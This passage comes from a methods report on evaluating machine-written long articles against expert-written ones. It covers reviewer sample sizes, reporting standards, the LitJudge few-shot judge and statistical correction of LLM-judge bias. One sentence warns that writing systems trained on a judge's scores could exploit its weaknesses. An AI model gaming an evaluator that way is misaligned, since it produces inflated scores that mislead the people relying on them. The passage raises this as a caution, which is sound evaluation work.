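| 3 | 104 | 312 | 1,976 |
| 5 | 86 | 430 | 1,806 |
| 10 | 72 | 720 | 1,872 |

When suitable human articles already exist, one reviewer per pair takes the least work, but some pairs should have a second so the organiser can measure agreement. When every human article has to be commissioned, five or six reviewers per pair is about the cheapest arrangement. At the $31 an hour that Hwang and colleagues paid their experts, the 1,806 hours would cost about $56,000. With fewer than 59 pairs, no number of reviewers would be enough.

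The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, which a pilot study should replace with an estimate. The correlation roughly equals chance-corrected agreement, which was 0.13 for the translators who judged whole articles in 2018 and at most 0.42 for GDPval's graders. With five reviewers per pair, correlations of 0.13 and 0.42 would require 59 and 104 pairs. Closer agreement requires more pairs because, if reviewers nearly always agree, the fifth verdict on a pair adds little to the first four, and new information has to come from new articles.

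The number of pairs needed depends even more on the size of the difference. With five reviewers per pair and a correlation of 0.3, detecting a 70% preference takes 21 pairs, while detecting a 55% preference takes 345. The organiser therefore has to judge how small a difference would still affect the decision.

Failing to find a difference does not show that the machine is as good as the expert. If the 86-pair study had split exactly 50–50, the 95% interval would run from about 43% to 57%, so reviewers might still prefer the human article 57% of the time. The organiser also needs extra pairs to make up for indecisive verdicts, about 96 in total if a tenth of the verdicts are ties or "both bad".

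### Articles and reviewers are both samples

A publisher wants to know how well the system will do on future articles with other readers, not just on the 86 topics and the people in the study. The analysis therefore has to treat both the articles and the reviewers as random samples from larger groups. The calculation above does this for articles but assumes that differences between reviewers average out, which they may not if a few people do all the reviewing.

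Suppose the panel as a whole prefers the human article 60% of the time, but individual reviewers' rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If we ignore this variation, the 95% interval for the 86-pair study is about 53% to 67%. If ten reviewers share the work, the true interval is closer to 51% to 69%. With only five reviewers, it is about 49% to 71%, which includes an even split. Giving the same five people more articles would not solve this, because it would only measure their own tastes more precisely.

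A mixed-effects model can produce uncertainty intervals that account for variation both between articles and between reviewers. A simpler check is to leave out one reviewer at a time and recalculate the result. If the preference for one type of article disappears without a particular reviewer, the study has too few reviewers to support a general claim.

### What to decide in advance and what to publish

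Few researchers plan or report their human evaluations this carefully. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from language-processing conferences that used people to evaluate long machine-written text. They looked for 20 basic facts about each evaluation, such as how the researchers recruited and instructed the graders. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of these, but more than half reported seven or fewer.

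None of the 284 papers Mei and colleagues reviewed used a power calculation to choose its sample size. The usual number of graders was three, and only about half of the papers with more than one grader reported how well the graders agreed. Mei and colleagues gave credit for even a vague mention of an item, so reporting is probably worse than these figures show.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a template for recording how researchers ran a human evaluation, including any human-written texts that graders saw alongside a system's output. The latest version, 3.0, dates from 2025. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that researchers can fill in most of the datasheet before the study begins, and its own questions cover statistical power and the graders' background.

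For medical text, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* proposes a procedure called QUEST, based on a review of 142 studies. QUEST has an adjudication stage and treats safety and harm as a separate criterion, so reviewers can record that a well-written answer is dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. For the human side of the comparison, it covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers found them and what resources they could use. These details are equally relevant to the people who write the human articles for a panel.

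Before anyone reads an article, the organiser should fix:

- the main question, the smallest difference that would matter, and the number of pairs and reviewers
- how to count ties, "both bad" verdicts and missing reviews
- the penalty for each kind of error, and who settles disputes
- the rules for replacing topics and excluding reviewers
- the version, settings and prompt of any LLM judge.

Afterwards, the organiser should publish:

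- both articles in every pair, with the brief and the hours the human writers spent
- the instructions and the score sheet as reviewers saw them
- each reviewer's verdicts under a code name, before and after adjudication
- the disputed errors, with the evidence on each side
- any departure from the plan.

### Letting a metric grade the same articles

An automatic metric used alongside the panel should score every article the panel reads, including the human-written ones. The organiser can then compare how often the panel prefers the human article with how often the metric scores it higher. If the panel prefers it in 60% of pairs and the metric scores it higher in 35%, the metric is biased towards the machine by 25 percentage points. The organiser should report agreement on pairs of machine articles separately, because high agreement there can hide this bias in a combined figure.

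A metric with a large gap may still be useful for comparing two versions of the same system, but it should not be used as evidence that the system writes as well as an expert. The gap needs to be measured again whenever the judge, its prompt or the writing system changes.

### LitJudge: teaching a judge with expert verdicts

One way to narrow the gap is to show the judge how experts decided similar cases. Zhao and colleagues did this with LitJudge, which adds up to three examples of each of three kinds to the judge's prompt:

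- **Similar structure:** earlier comparisons in which the drafts' headings and opening sentences follow a similar pattern, with the experts' verdicts. These are meant to help with judging structure.
- **Similar content:** earlier comparisons on the closest topics, also with verdicts. They show what experts accept as adequate coverage and citation.
- **Research gaps:** short statements of open questions from human drafts, chosen to be relevant but different from one another. They show what a good research suggestion looks like.

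Giving Qwen3-235B selected examples before it judged the systems raised the correlation between its ranking and the experts' ranking from 0.467 to 0.792 on overall utility. The correlation rose from 0.430 to 0.842 on research suggestions, but only from 0.552 to 0.576 on coverage. The same number of randomly chosen examples raised the correlation on overall utility to 0.634, so about half of that improvement came from having any examples.

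A correlation of 0.792 does not establish that LitJudge corrected the main mistake, because a judge can score 0.82 while ranking the human drafts sixth. The result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge is more convincing. LitJudge raised its correlation from 0.809 to 0.976. If the experts ranked the human drafts first, as they did in the main results, a correlation that high with ten entrants is possible only if the judge ranked them first or second. The gain with Llama 4 Maverick was small, from 0.636 to 0.673, so the method needs testing on each model.

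The research-gap examples come only from human drafts, so LitJudge could learn to recognise how human researchers write suggestions without learning which suggestions are good. It would then agree with experts more often when they prefer the human draft, but fail when a machine wrote the better one. Testing it on pairs in which the experts preferred the machine draft would reveal the problem.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge trained on expert preferences may reward mainstream styles and fashionable topics and discourage unconventional work. They recommend using it for development and for sorting drafts, but not as a replacement for expert review. They also suggest using its scores to train writing systems, which could lead those systems to exploit the judge's remaining weaknesses.

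### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises researchers never to run statistical tests on an LLM judge's scores as if they were human ones. In its simulations, the risk of a false finding was often highest when the judge and human graders agreed almost perfectly. A judge can grade thousands of pairs for little money, and with enough scores, even a slight bias in the judge can look like a significant difference.

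Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of expert scores to correct the judge. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic formula, which in this setting is

estimate = judge's mean on the large set + mean of (expert score − judge score) on the small set

Suppose experts and an automatic judge score human and machine articles out of ten, and the organiser subtracts the machine's score from the human's in each pair, so a positive difference favours the human. The judge's average difference over 1,000 pairs is −0.8, which favours the machine. On another 100 pairs, the experts' average is +0.5 and the judge's is −0.9, so the experts are 1.4 points more favourable to the human articles. Adding this gap to the judge's average for the large set gives a corrected estimate of −0.8 + 1.4 = +0.6, which favours the human articles.

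The correction removes the bias, but its precision depends on how closely the judge follows the experts from pair to pair. If both sets of differences have a standard deviation of 2, the table shows how many expert-graded pairs would give the same precision without a judge:

| Correlation between judge and experts | Basic formula | With the judge's scores weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 200 pairs | 239 pairs |
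| 0.3 | 67 pairs | 109 pairs |

With a correlation of 0.8, the judge makes the 100 expert-graded pairs as informative as more than 200. With a correlation of 0.3, the basic formula is worse than ignoring the judge, because it adds the judge's random errors to the experts'. The weighted version avoids this by multiplying the judge's scores by a number close to zero when the judge is uninformative, but the weak judge still adds only as much information as nine more expert-graded pairs.

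According to Chen, Guo and Li, the share of expert work saved is roughly the square of the correlation when the large set is much bigger than the small one. The saving is about 64% at a correlation of 0.8 and 9% at 0.3. Arawjo considers a judge worth using when the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. His software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human scores.

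Real judges can fall short of these levels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested the weighted version on 5,360 comparisons in which language models' preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and the gain was marginal.

The correlation that matters is between a metric's and the experts' differences in score for two articles on the same topic, not between their scores for single articles. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) bases its measure of a metric's usefulness on these differences. An automatic judge might give low marks to both articles on a difficult topic, just as experts do, but fail to identify the better one. Its scores would correlate with the experts' across topics, but it would save almost no work in comparing humans with machines.

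Gao and colleagues tested the method on translation data. The 95% intervals calculated from one LLM judge's scores alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone. But in simulations with few human scores, the standard significance test produced too many false positives, and a test based on randomly reversing the signs of the differences was more reliable. The method has not been tested in the same way on long articles.

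For yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an article is publishable, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent correction, which starts with the share of articles the judge approves and subtracts the amount by which the judge's approval rate exceeds the experts' on the small set.

The expert-graded pairs have to be drawn at random from the same population as the large set. If the 100 pairs in the example had contained only machine articles, the experts and the judge might have agreed on average. The correction would then have been zero, and the final estimate would have stayed at −0.8, which still includes the judge's bias against human writing.

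The method also reduces only the number of expert reviews needed, not the number of articles that must be written. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates that when the squared correlation is 0.70, 65 expert reviews match the precision of 200 if the judge grades 2,000 items, and 100 are enough if it grades 400. The number can never fall below 60, however many items the judge grades. But when machine-written articles are compared with expert-written ones, 2,000 pairs require 2,000 human articles. A publisher with a large archive could supply them, but an organiser who has to commission each one could not.

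These calculations also need an estimate of the correlation from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates it, the study will have too few expert reviews. Kim shows that an organiser can save more by sending experts mainly to the kinds of item that the judge predicts badly. In one example with two equally large groups, the cheapest plan gave 33 expert reviews to the group with a squared correlation of 0.8 and 61 to the group with 0.3. The analysis then has to weight the groups properly, or the badly predicted items will count for too much in the result.
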